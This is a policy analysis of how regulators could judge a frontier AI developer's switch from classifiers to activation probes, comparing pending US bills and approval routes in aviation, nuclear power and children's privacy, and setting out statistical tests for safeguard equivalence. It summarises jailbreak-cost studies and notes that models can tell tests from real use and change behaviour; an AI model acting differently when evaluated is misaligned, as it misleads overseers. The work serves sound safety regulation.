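Suppose one of the largest developers, which the bill defines as those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, replaced its classifier with probes. The switch would probably count as a "material modification" of its framework, a term that includes any significant change in how the developer mitigates catastrophic risk. The developer would have to publish a justification within 30 days after the change. An auditor would check once a year that the developer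 was following the amended framework. Separately, an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government, would judge whether the mitigations were adequate and would have access to unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The probes would not need prior approval, so a good replacement could be used immediately. A bad one could be too, and it would stay in use until the verifier or an incident exposed it.

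The verifier also applies an unusual standard, under which mitigation is acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A replacement therefore doesn't have to be as safe as the method it replaces. If probes let through slightly more attacks than the classifier but blocked far fewer innocent users, the developer could argue that the benefits had grown by more than the risk. The test could also allow more risk as models become more useful. A regulator that wants replacements to be at least as safe would need to add that requirement.

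The bill sensibly guards against outdated checking. To get a licence, a verifier must explain how its benchmarks and methods will keep pace with the technology, and the Under Secretary must revoke the licence if those methods become obsolete. So a verifier that could only test text filters would have to learn to test probes or lose its licence. This is part of the reason Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, supports the bill. In a statement on Capitol Releases, he argues that freezing rules in place won't work.

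Verifiers might still be wary of new methods, because a verifier can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate mitigations, unless it had warned the developer and recommended an adequate fix. Private lawsuits are less of a risk, since PolicyRisk's *HR9925* describes broad immunity for verifiers except in cases of wilful misconduct. Trahan's office lists no similar immunity for developers in its summary of the whole bill, and the bill preserves generally applicable laws. A developer whose probes failed could probably still face a negligence suit, even if it had followed its framework and satisfied its verifier.

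The original bill would also have limited the kind of intervention Anthropic experienced in June. The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model only on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and the government could not use any other federal power to do so. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, so a developer would at least learn what its replacement safeguard had to achieve.

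### Three bills and three ways to judge a new method

In September, senators were discussing a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Developers would choose their own methods but have to defend them when asked. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups wanted more, and urged Senate leaders in a letter to have the government set binding standards, because companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety".

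The latest bills divide in the same way. Hashim and colleagues compare three: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act of Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones.

Targeted News Service reported that Trahan published a summary of the revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow. Obernolte has not formally joined the bill. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verification organisations, so a developer with a new mitigation would mainly have to convince its verifier.

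Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, and it too relies on private verifiers. A developer would presumably defend its probes in its application for each model. A formal decision would give more certainty than current federal practice does. But approval of one model would not add probes to any list of accepted methods, and the next developer to use them might have to make the whole case again.

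The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November, and Beyer was still asking for comments on the forthcoming text, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The government would set safety standards, and its own evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Violations would carry civil penalties. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills.

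How the draft would treat a new method depends on whether officials write the standards as results or as techniques. Only standards for results would let a developer switch to probes, with the evaluators testing the outcome. The draft already leans towards naming a method in one power, which would let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". A developer that replaced some human reviewers with an automated monitor could then break the rule even if the monitor caught more problems. Officials may still have good reasons to insist on humans, since an automated monitor could share the flaws of the model it watches. But human reviewers would then be a mandatory method, and a developer should not expect to replace them by showing better results.

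The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues mention no exemption for developers that met the federal standards, so compliance may not protect them in court. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. For much of that time, developers could be ordered to stop before they have standards to follow.

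The three bills also leave stronger state laws in place. This is a large change from Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, which would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The original FRONTIER Act would also have barred new state obligations on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Without such a clause, federal acceptance of a new method doesn't change a developer's obligations under state law. A developer that had won federal acceptance of its probes would still have to amend its California framework before using them if it had committed to a classifier in that framework.

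| Rule and status | Obligation | Accepted method | Route for alternatives | Updating mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force); New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish a safety framework and follow it | None in law; the developer's own framework binds it | Amend the framework | The developer revises its framework |
| Texas TRAIGA (enacted) | Obey the Act's prohibitions | NIST's framework or another recognised one, as a defence | Show that the new safeguard went through the recognised process | NIST revises its framework, or others gain recognition |
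| Illinois, Maryland and Vermont liability bills (pending at Fryc's survey) | Avoid liability for defective products | "Industry best practices", as a defence | Persuade a court that the new method is consistent with best practice | Industry practice changes |
| Federal pre-release review (in operation) | Give the government early access, voluntarily in form | None published | Private discussion with officials | Officials' discretion |
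| Original FRONTIER Act (in committee) | Publish and follow a framework; the largest developers also need a verifier | None listed; frameworks must incorporate "widely-accepted" practices | Publish a justification within 30 days; the verifier judges adequacy | Yearly review of framework rules; verifiers must keep methods current |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (summary published in November 2026) | Undergo evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | None | Convince the verifier | The regulator and verifiers change their evaluations |
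| MONITOR Act (introduced December 2026) | Get approval before releasing a model | None identified | Make the case in the application | The regulator changes its evaluations |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Meet government standards and pass government tests | Depends on the standards | Free if the standard states a result; closed if it names a technique | The government revises its standards |

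## How do other regulators handle requests to use a different method?

Under some of the American bills, even after one developer won acceptance for its probes, the next might have to make the whole case again. Among regulators in older fields, those in aviation and nuclear power mostly approve an alternative method only for the company that asked, while the US Federal Trade Commission approves it for everyone.

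### Aviation: individual approvals with public reasons

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft designs against detailed safety rules. If a design can't comply with a rule as written, the manufacturer can ask for a finding of "equivalent level of safety". It must show that something else makes up for the shortfall, such as a design change, extra equipment or a limit on how pilots may operate the aircraft. This is a bigger departure than leaving a safe harbour, because the rule is binding.

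Under the FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014), an order the FAA still lists as active, a manufacturer that wants to use a different method must make the request and supply all the data. FAA staff then open an issue paper, which records the problem, the FAA's position, the manufacturer's position and the conclusion. Specialists compare the paper with similar ones from other projects to keep decisions consistent. If the two sides can't agree, the FAA can write the conclusion alone. The FAA has no fixed deadline, but it must approve the finding before it certifies the design, so a slow decision can delay the whole aircraft.

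The order includes a sample issue paper about an imaginary aircraft with titanium engine mounts. The mounts must be fireproof, which the regulations define as "equivalent to steel", and titanium might not carry loads as well as steel when it is very hot. In the sample, the FAA turns this comparison into a test in which the mounts must hold in a flame of about 2,000 degrees Fahrenheit for 15 minutes. By default, they must bear the highest loads expected in flight for the first five minutes, after which engineers may assume that the crew has shut down the engine. Any material that passes the test is acceptable. A regulator that wanted probes to be "equivalent to a classifier" would likewise have to decide which attacks both must withstand, and for how long.

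Once the FAA agrees that a design is equally safe, it publishes a memorandum that names the rule, describes the compensating features and explains why they are enough, leaving out proprietary details. The finding covers only that project, and only the same applicant can use the FAA's shortcut for carrying old issue papers over to a new project. But a competitor can read the memorandum and model its own request on it. Under the order, an identical issue paper across numerous projects "indicates mature policy suitable for written guidance".

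The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) runs a system closer to a safe harbour. It publishes "acceptable means of compliance", which are optional but carry a presumption of compliance, so national authorities must accept that an airline following them is obeying the law. An airline may choose an alternative means of compliance instead. It then loses the presumption, and the burden of proof "rests fully with you", as EASA tells companies in *What are alternative means of compliance (AltMoC)?*

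In several fields, including air operations and aircrew licensing, the airline also needs its national authority's approval before it starts using an alternative means, according to EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Alternative Means of Compliance (AltMoC)*. Under EASA's criteria, a change as small as adding a field to one of its standard forms may count as an alternative means, but an editorial change does not.

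Another airline that wants to use the same alternative must get its own approval. A national authority can also issue an alternative for all the organisations it oversees, but authorities in other countries don't have to accept it. In the fields that require prior approval, the authorities must report alternatives to EASA, which publishes a list. According to CAA Poland's *Alternative Means of Compliance*, EASA can then assess the alternative positively, ask the authority to examine it further, or recommend that the authority revoke it immediately. EASA may also propose a good alternative as a new acceptable means. This requires consultation, and would give everyone who used the new means the presumption of compliance.

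### Nuclear power: optional guides that a licence can make binding

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes regulatory guides, which describe methods its staff accept for meeting its regulations. The NRC's standard wording is that guides "are not substitutes for regulations, and compliance with them is not required". A licence applicant or holder may use another method if it shows the staff that the method satisfies the regulations.

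The regulator judges the alternative method against the regulation, so the applicant doesn't have to match the method in the guide. If the guide's method is safer than the regulation requires, a somewhat weaker alternative could still pass.

NRC staff assess an alternative method as part of the licence review, so it has no separate timetable. Their acceptance applies only to that licence, and another company has to make its own case. Each case takes up the regulator's time as well as the company's. The NRC lists saving staff resources among the benefits of following a guide, and the EU's AI Office, which has few staff, would have the same reason to prefer that developers follow the code.

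The NRC's *Health Physics Questions and Answers* notes that compliance with a guide becomes mandatory when the NRC makes the guide a condition of a licence, which is common for companies licensed to handle radioactive materials. California's law has a similar effect on the methods that AI developers name in their own frameworks.

The NRC makes new methods available to everyone by revising its guides. It publishes drafts for public comment, and another NRC document states that its policy is to endorse industry guidance and consensus standards where appropriate. When the NRC withdraws a guide, existing licensees may keep using it but new applicants should not, according to the NRC's *Regulatory Guides*.

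### British workplace safety: explain it to the court

British employers can depart from an approved code of practice without applying for permission. These codes give practical guidance on meeting legal duties, and the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator, approves them with a government minister's consent. Under section 17 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, failing to follow a code is not in itself an offence, but it affects how a criminal trial proceeds.

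Suppose a code calls for a fixed guard around a saw, and an employer instead installs a light beam that stops the blade when a hand comes near. If an inspector prosecutes, the prosecution must prove that the employer did not follow a relevant part of the code. The court then treats the corresponding part of the offence as proved, unless the employer shows that the light beam met the legal duty in another way. An employer that had followed the code would not bear this burden of proof.

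This lets employers adopt a better method as soon as they find it. But no official has to tell them beforehand whether the method is good enough, and many will never find out. If an employer wins in court, the code stays the same until the regulator revises it, and the next employer to use a light beam must still be ready to defend it.

A trial after the event would come too late for the worst risks from frontier models. The rule on burden of proof could still be useful if a regulator applied it earlier, such as when reviewing a developer's safety case before release.

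### Children's privacy: approval for everyone

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires online services to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it through a rule that lists accepted ways to check that the person consenting is the child's parent, such as using a payment card. A service may also use a method that is not on the list if it is "reasonably calculated, in light of available technology", to ensure that the person consenting is the parent.

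A company can rely on its own judgment of an unlisted method, or it can ask the FTC to approve the method. Under the regulation, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Voluntary Commission approval processes*, any interested party may apply, but must describe the method in detail and analyse how it meets the standard. The FTC then invites public comment and must decide in writing within 120 days. Once the FTC approves a method, any company may use it.

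Riyo (2015) applied on 30 June 2015 with a method it called "face match to verified photo identification". A parent photographs a passport or driving licence, and software checks the document's fonts, holograms and microprint. The parent then takes a selfie. The software looks for small movements, such as a blink, to confirm that a live person is present, and compares the face with the one on the document.

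The FTC published the application in August. The Center for Digital Democracy (CDD), a consumer group, asked for more time to comment, and the FTC extended the comment period by 11 days (*Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule Proposed Parental Consent Method*, 2015). CDD urged the FTC to reject the application. It doubted that facial recognition was accurate enough, thought children could get around the system, and warned about what would happen to the data. The FTC later postponed its decision at Riyo's request.

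On 18 November, 140 days after receiving the application, the FTC approved the method by a 4–0 vote. In its letter to the company, the FTC (2015) answered the objections. CDD had cited a test in which software searched for one face among many, whereas Riyo's software compared only two photographs, which is much easier. Trained staff would also check each match, and the software could read the date of birth on a passport and reject children who used their own. The FTC found the method more rigorous than one already on its list, which checks an identity document against a database, because the new method confirmed that the person using the document was its owner.

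The public evidence was more limited than this suggests. Riyo's application relied on testimonials, industry awards and the technology's use by companies such as Bank of America and United Airlines. When the FTC asked about false positives and false negatives, Riyo answered in confidence, and its answers are blacked out in the public version. Outsiders therefore could not check the error rates of a method that the FTC allowed every company to use.

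The approval covered the general technique, not Riyo's particular software, on the condition that companies deleted the images promptly and used them for nothing else. Riyo had an exclusive licence to use that software for COPPA compliance, so competitors could copy the method but had to find other technology. That may be part of why a small company would pay for an application that could also benefit its rivals.

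The 2025 amendments added Riyo's method to the general list more than nine years after its approval. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) lists it beside a method that the FTC (2013) had approved for a company called Imperium, in which parents answer questions that a child would find difficult. The delay did little harm, because any company could already rely on the individual approvals.

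### Refusals and other routes

The FTC has also rejected applications. In 2013 AssertID proposed to verify parents through their social-media connections. The FTC refused because there wasn't yet enough research or market testing to show that the method worked. It also cited evidence of fake Facebook profiles, MediaPost reported.

A later refusal shows how the procedure can stall. In June 2023 the Entertainment Software Rating Board and its partners applied to use software that estimates from a person's face whether they are an adult. The application drew 354 comments, some of which raised concerns about deepfakes, and the FTC extended its deadline twice. One of the partners, Yoti, had sent its software to NIST for testing, but the results weren't ready, and the applicants asked for another 90 days. On 29 March 2024 the FTC (2024) refused the application without taking a position on the merits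 and invited them to apply again. Waiting for an independent test was sensible, but the refusal left the applicants and everyone else without a ruling on the software that they could rely on.

Some applications are unnecessary. The FTC told iVeriFly that its method, which combined a Social Security number check with personal questions, was only a variation on methods the agency had already accepted. An AI regulator would need a similar way to screen out minor variations, or developers might have to seek approval each time they retrained a filter.

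The FTC can also add a method without an application. The 2025 amendments let companies get consent by text message with a further confirming step, as commenters on the draft had suggested. Because a child could easily answer the first text, the FTC limited this to companies that don't disclose the child's information to others. In February 2026 it announced that it would use its discretion in enforcing COPPA so that more companies could adopt age-verification technology, according to Cooley's *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Discretion Policy to Incentivize Use of Age Verification* (2026). Such a promise can cover many methods at once, but it is the weakest kind of safe harbour.

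### Private or general approval?

| Procedure | Who applies | Who must show what | Time | Published? | May others use the method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA equivalence finding | The manufacturer | The manufacturer: other features give the safety the rule intended | No fixed deadline; before certification | Yes, without proprietary details | Each project needs its own finding |
| EASA alternative means | An airline or other regulated organisation | The applicant: it still complies with the rule | Before use, in several fields | EASA lists the alternatives reported to it | Each needs approval, unless its authority has issued the method for all |
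| NRC alternative to a guide | A licensee or licence applicant | The applicant: the method satisfies the regulations | Part of the licensing work | Usually, in the licensing record | Each makes its own case |
| British code of practice | Nobody | The employer, if prosecuted: it met the duty another way | Only if a case reaches court | Only through the court case | There is no approval to share |
| FTC consent method | Any interested party | The applicant: the method is reasonably calculated to reach a parent | 120 days, often extended | Yes, apart from confidential data | Yes, on the same conditions |

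The last column matters most for frontier AI. Private approval suits methods, such as probes, whose safety depends on the system around them. If the regulator approved probes for only one developer, a mistake would affect only that company.

But if four developers moved to probes, the regulator would have to examine much the same argument four times. Secrecy would make this worse, as it does under the EU code. Developers could also keep an old safeguard instead of switching to a better one to avoid the paperwork.

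General approval spreads both good and bad methods faster, so it needs stronger evidence and clear conditions. For probes, the regulator might require each developer to reach a certain result in red-team tests on its own model, and to retrain and retest the probes for every new version. These conditions would still involve a good deal of individual checking, but nobody would have to argue again about whether probes can work in principle.

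The FAA's arrangement looks like the best starting point. The regulator would approve the first developer's probes for that developer alone and publish its reasons, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. If it was writing the same decision for a third or fourth developer, it would draft general conditions. This would provide the route to wider adoption that the EU code lacks.

### Where the comparison with frontier AI is weak

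The FAA can wait for the same issue to come up in many projects. A regulator with seven frontier developers may see the same issue four times at most, and leaving out the company's name won't hide who applied. Having so few developers does make individual review more practical. The FTC could hardly examine the consent system of every children's website, so it needed general approvals more than an AI regulator would.

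People who write jailbreaks study the safeguards they want to defeat, whereas an engine fire does not adapt to the tests engineers ran on the engine mounts. A finding that a safeguard resisted jailbreaks would therefore be worth very little ten years later. Of the four fields, children's privacy comes closest to this problem, since children and impostors try to fool the checks. Even there, the FTC has been slow to re-examine a method it approved. When commenters on the 2025 amendments raised concerns about the privacy of face matching and the accuracy of its human reviewers, the FTC replied that the conditions and statements in its 2015 approval had largely dealt with them.

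Aviation regulators also have a long record of failures to learn from. The flame test in the FAA's sample paper goes back to a document from 1961, and engineers have since seen how aircraft behave in real fires. Nobody has a comparable record of attempts to build biological weapons with a frontier model. A year without a disaster is weak evidence that probes are as good as classifiers, because there might have been no disaster with either. A frontier AI regulator would therefore have to rely far more on tests it designed itself.

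The technology also changes faster than regulators decide these requests. Riyo waited 140 days for an answer, and the face-estimation group waited ten months to be told to apply again. A frontier developer could release a new model in that time and would then have to retrain its probes. An approval that covered only the version in the application might be out of date when it arrived, so the regulator would also have to approve a way of updating the safeguard.

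## What evidence should show that an alternative is at least as good?

When a developer replaces its classifier with probes, it will probably tell the regulator that the probes are at least as good. A regulator can test this claim of equivalence in six steps:

1. Write down the objective and the threat, including who might attack and with what skill, time and money.
2. Choose the comparator, which is the method that the alternative has to match.
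3. Measure both methods under the same conditions.
4. Look for failures that the accepted method didn't have.
5. Examine all the developer's safeguards together.
6. State what would bring the finding to an end.

### The threat and the comparator

A fair test of a safety method depends on the threat it is meant to counter. A filter that stops a casual user may not stop a trained biologist who has six months to try to get past it. The Frontier Model Forum treats threat modelling, which means identifying likely attackers and their methods, as the basis for choosing and assessing mitigations.

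The regulator also has to define what counts as a failure. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested a successor to Anthropic's original classifiers by giving red-teamers eight harmful questions and asking for one jailbreak strategy that worked on all of them. An answer counted as a success for the attacker if it earned at least half the marks of an answer from a model without safeguards. The test largely reused the protocol from the original classifiers, which makes it easier to compare the two systems.

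The alternative should be compared with the accepted method as it performs now, on the developer's current model and against current attacks. Suppose the accepted method is a classifier that let through 0.5% of attacks when the regulator listed it, and attackers have since learnt to get 2% through. Probes that let through 1% would be an improvement, but would fail a comparison with the old figure. Conversely, if developers have retrained their classifiers since the listing and cut the share of attacks let through from 2% to 1%, probes that let through 2% would match the old figure but be worse than the current classifiers.

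A developer that has just switched methods can easily run this comparison because it still has its old classifier and can test both methods on the same model. A company that never had a classifier would need to borrow or build one.

The alternative must be no more than a stated margin worse than the accepted method, and its own failure rate must stay below a ceiling based on the objective. The ceiling is needed because the accepted method may no longer keep the risk acceptable. If attackers now beat the classifier a fifth of the time, probes that do equally well are also inadequate. If the classifier exceeds the ceiling too, the regulator needs to reconsider keeping it on the list of accepted methods, whatever it decides about the probes.

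A more capable model can also make an old safeguard inadequate. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model the company had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded that it needed stronger safeguards. A safeguard that lets through 2% of harmful requests might be tolerable for a weak model, but with Astra the same failure rate would let users get much more dangerous help.

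### How many attempts are enough?

Suppose red-teamers make 300 independent attempts to get past the probes and none succeeds. If the true failure rate were 1%, this would happen about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the regulator can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. When no attempt succeeds, the 95% upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts.

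Comparing two methods takes more work. The usual tool is a non-inferiority test, common in drug trials, which checks that a new method isn't worse than the old one by more than a chosen margin. Say the classifier fails on 2% of attempts and the regulator will tolerate one extra percentage point. The regulator accepts a 5% risk of approving probes that are really a full point worse. It also wants an 80% chance of approving probes that are really just as good, which statisticians call 80% power. Each method then needs this many attempts:

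n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 2,400

The two numbers in the first bracket are the normal distribution values for the 5% risk and the 80% power. The next part reflects how much two measured rates of around 2% vary by chance. The last number is the margin squared.

If the classifier failed 48 times in 2,400 attempts, the probes could fail up to about 55 times and still pass. They would not pass with 60 failures, because the true difference could plausibly be as large as 1.2 percentage points, even though the measured difference would be only half a point.

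Small tests can make two methods look equivalent even if one is worse. If the accepted method and the alternative each failed six times in 300 attempts, the alternative's true failure rate could still be almost two percentage points higher. A developer that reports "no significant difference" may simply have run too few tests to detect one.

The margin is a policy choice. A margin of one percentage point would let the number of failures rise by half, from 2% to 3%. Halving the margin would quadruple the attempts needed, to about 9,700 per method. Increases can also accumulate over successive approvals. If the regulator accepts probes at 3% and then accepts a third method that is one point worse than the probes, the failure rate will have doubled from 2% to 4%. The fixed ceiling prevents this from continuing.

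### What these numbers miss

The arithmetic assumes that each attempt is independent of the last, like patients in a drug trial. Real attackers learn from each attempt, and they can reuse and share whatever works. Even without learning, an attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Comparison requires valid measurement*). Measuring how much time or money an attacker needs to find a reliable jailbreak is often more useful.

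In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study for the safety research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which they defined as one that succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas of risk. They tested models from four developers in July 2026. Of 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks, 63 were universal against xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

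The team then had experts put together 500 jailbreaks. Of these, 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini. The share that worked against Grok had risen from 6% to 77%, although neither the model nor its safeguards had changed. A failure rate therefore means little unless the regulator knows how the testers chose their attacks.

Neither search found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues warn that this doesn't guarantee security. They also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, and such attacks are often more powerful.

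New methods also have an advantage in such tests. Attackers have had years to study text classifiers but much less time to study probes, so the first results will probably overstate how well probes work. The regulator could partly correct for this by telling the red team how the probes work and letting it practise before the scored test begins.

Testing can't directly measure the risk of rare catastrophes. As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues set the threshold for unacceptable risk at a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the rule of three, it would take about 30 million years without such an event to show that a system was below the threshold. Red-teamers can measure how often a filter lets through a dangerous answer, but the regulator must still estimate how many people would try to misuse one and whether they could follow the instructions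 and get the materials. The uncertainty in those estimates could easily matter more than a difference of one percentage point in the filter's performance.

Two safeguards could also look more alike than they are if the model behaves differently during tests. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's conclusion that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour. If a model refuses more often during tests, fewer harmful answers reach the probes or the classifier, and both will record few failures. Testers can reduce the problem by using a version of the model without refusal training and by checking samples of real traffic after release.

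### Can regulators compare results across developers?

One developer's published results for probes may not be comparable with another's for classifiers, so comparing them is not a reliable substitute for the paired test, even though it would take less work. Companies and researchers often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two such rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and are valid measures of it. Many published comparisons don't meet these conditions.

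In one example from Chouldechova's team, researchers had reported an 89% success rate for a new attack on a model and 31% for an older one. The new attack had 392 attempts at each harmful request and counted as successful if any of them worked, whereas the older attack had only one attempt. To show how much repetition alone can raise the success rate, the team put plain harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. Most of the sophisticated jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored below 60% on that model, though that study used a different judge.

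The judge is usually another language model, and its mistakes can create differences that don't exist. The expected result is:

measured rate = (real successes the judge catches × true rate) + (failed attacks it wrongly counts × (1 − true rate))

The first and third quantities are proportions, and a judge's mistakes can distort comparisons between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge that decides whether each attack succeeded is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each system.

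False alarms matter even more when real failures are rare. Suppose the classifier and the probes each fail to stop 2% of attacks, and the judge catches 90% of those failures. If the judge also wrongly counts 3% of failed attacks against the classifier as successes, but only 1% of those against the probes, the measured failure rates will be about 4.7% and 2.8%. The probes would look almost two points better even though the methods perform equally well, and that error is about twice the regulator's margin. Human reviewers should therefore check a sample of the judge's decisions for each method separately.

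*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) also warns that the apparent strength of an attack can depend heavily on the evaluator. The study measured how closely existing evaluators agreed with people, using the same underlying language model for every evaluator that needed one. An evaluator called JADES did best overall. If every developer used the same good evaluator, this source of confusion would largely disappear, although the evaluator's error rates could still differ between systems.

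Shared benchmarks are a step toward such evidence. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) tested eight models with openly available weights on the same harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without jailbreaks to 18.65% with them. Three models gave fewer unsafe responses when jailbreaks were used. They may have been robust or have refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, but errors in the evaluation could also explain the result. The automated judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe.

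The benchmark has only 24 base requests for each type of harm. Running all eleven of its scored attacks on them would produce 264 results per type, but these would not be independent trials, because each request would be used eleven times. The benchmark can reveal a weak safeguard, but a regulator shouldn't use it to decide whether probes are within one percentage point of a classifier.

Large differences are easier to trust than small ones. The cost of breaking the models in the FAR.AI tests varied more than a hundredfold, and estimating it in other ways changed the figures but not the ranking. A regulator could use results like these to decide which developers to examine first, and use paired tests within each company to judge whether an alternative is at least as good as the method it replaces.

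### New failures and remaining safeguards

An improvement in one area can hide a lack of progress elsewhere. When Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.5 with Grok 4.3, experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in the older version and none in the newer one. In the other four areas, they found about as many in the newer version as in the older one, or more. The regulator should therefore set a margin for each type of harm, even though this requires more tests.

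Probes can also fail in ways that a text classifier can't, for example after a model update, so testers should measure performance before and after a typical update. They should also count how many harmless requests each method blocks, because a safeguard can get a perfect safety score by blocking everything. For this reason, Maple and colleagues recommend considering safety scores alongside the system's capabilities.

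Whether an alternative is as good can depend on the other safeguards used with it. Suppose a model's refusal training fails on 10% of attacks and a classifier misses 2%. If their failures are independent, only 0.2% of attacks get past both. Probes that replaced the classifier might also miss 2%, but they read the activations of the same model that was trained to refuse, so a prompt that defeats the refusal training could also mislead the probes. In the worst case, every attack that got past the probes would also defeat the refusal training, and 2% of attacks would succeed. That is ten times as many as with the classifier, although a test of the two filters alone would have found them equal.

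Developers in the Frontier Model Forum already test safeguards individually and in combination. The regulator should ask for both sets of results, because testing safeguards individually helps engineers find the cause of a failure, and testing the whole system comes closer to what an attacker would face.

### Methods that don't share a failure rate

Some alternatives can't be measured in the same unit as the method they replace. Suppose a developer stops screening answers about virology and instead offers them only to researchers whose identity and employer it has checked. The failure rates of the two methods can't be compared directly, because a filter failure gives someone one dangerous answer, while a vetting failure gives someone as many as they want.

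The regulator can instead estimate how many people would get serious help under each arrangement. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse the model. With screening, 20 of them eventually get a useful answer. With vetting, 10 get in, some by using a stolen account and others because they are real scientists with bad intentions. Vetting lets through fewer people, but it could be more dangerous because those 10 are probably more skilled than the 20 and will get more help.

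To improve on guesses like these, the developer could hire testers to apply with false documents or borrowed accounts. It could also measure how long its staff take to notice suspicious use and close an account. These tests would not yield a margin in percentage points, so the regulator would have to judge the remaining risk directly against the objective. The regulator could also ask the developer to limit the damage from a mistaken approval, for example by logging what vetted users do and reviewing unusual accounts. If the evidence is still uncertain, the regulator may be more honest to grant provisional acceptance, which permits the alternative for a limited time while more evidence comes in, than to find it equivalent.

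### Putting the evidence into a safety case

Test results, estimates about attackers and judgments about other safeguards don't add up to a single number. A safety case explains why, together, they show that the system is safe enough. Buhl and colleagues divide one into four parts, which for the switch to probes might contain the following:

- **Scope:** the model, its users and the safeguards that the case covers.
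- **Objectives:** a ceiling on successful attacks, and a result no more than one point worse than the classifier's.
- **Arguments:** the reasons why the evidence shows that the developer has met those objectives.
- **Evidence:** the red-team reports, checks on the judge, threat estimates and samples of real traffic.

Reviewers should assume that the system is unsafe until the developer's case convinces them otherwise, so gaps in the evidence count against the developer. The developer must also explain why its tests are relevant, not just present good results.

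The scope also helps determine when the finding lapses. In the example from Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and tools, and for a certain amount of further training. It must write a new case once the model exceeds either allowance. For probes, other triggers might be a new model version, a new kind of attack that beats them, or a change to any safeguard the argument relies on.

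*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that audit findings should lapse automatically once a key assumption stops holding. It notes that changes to a system can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. A finding with only an annual expiry date could stay in force for months after a model update had broken the probes.

Developers have begun to adopt safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

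In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described different safeguards for each stage of a model's life. During research the company focuses on containing the model, then on testing its alignment and monitoring it inside the company, and finally on misuse and misalignment at scale. A safety case would need evidence suited to the stage it covers. If a developer showed that its probes stop customers' jailbreaks, that evidence would mostly bear on the last stage and would reveal little about whether the model might try to escape a test environment.

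Critics doubt that AI companies are using safety cases properly. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that engineers in older industries develop a safety case from initial design until the system is retired. Much of the work on frontier AI instead treats it as something to write after development, to argue that a model is safe because tests found no serious problem. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and tests are only part of the argument for its safety.

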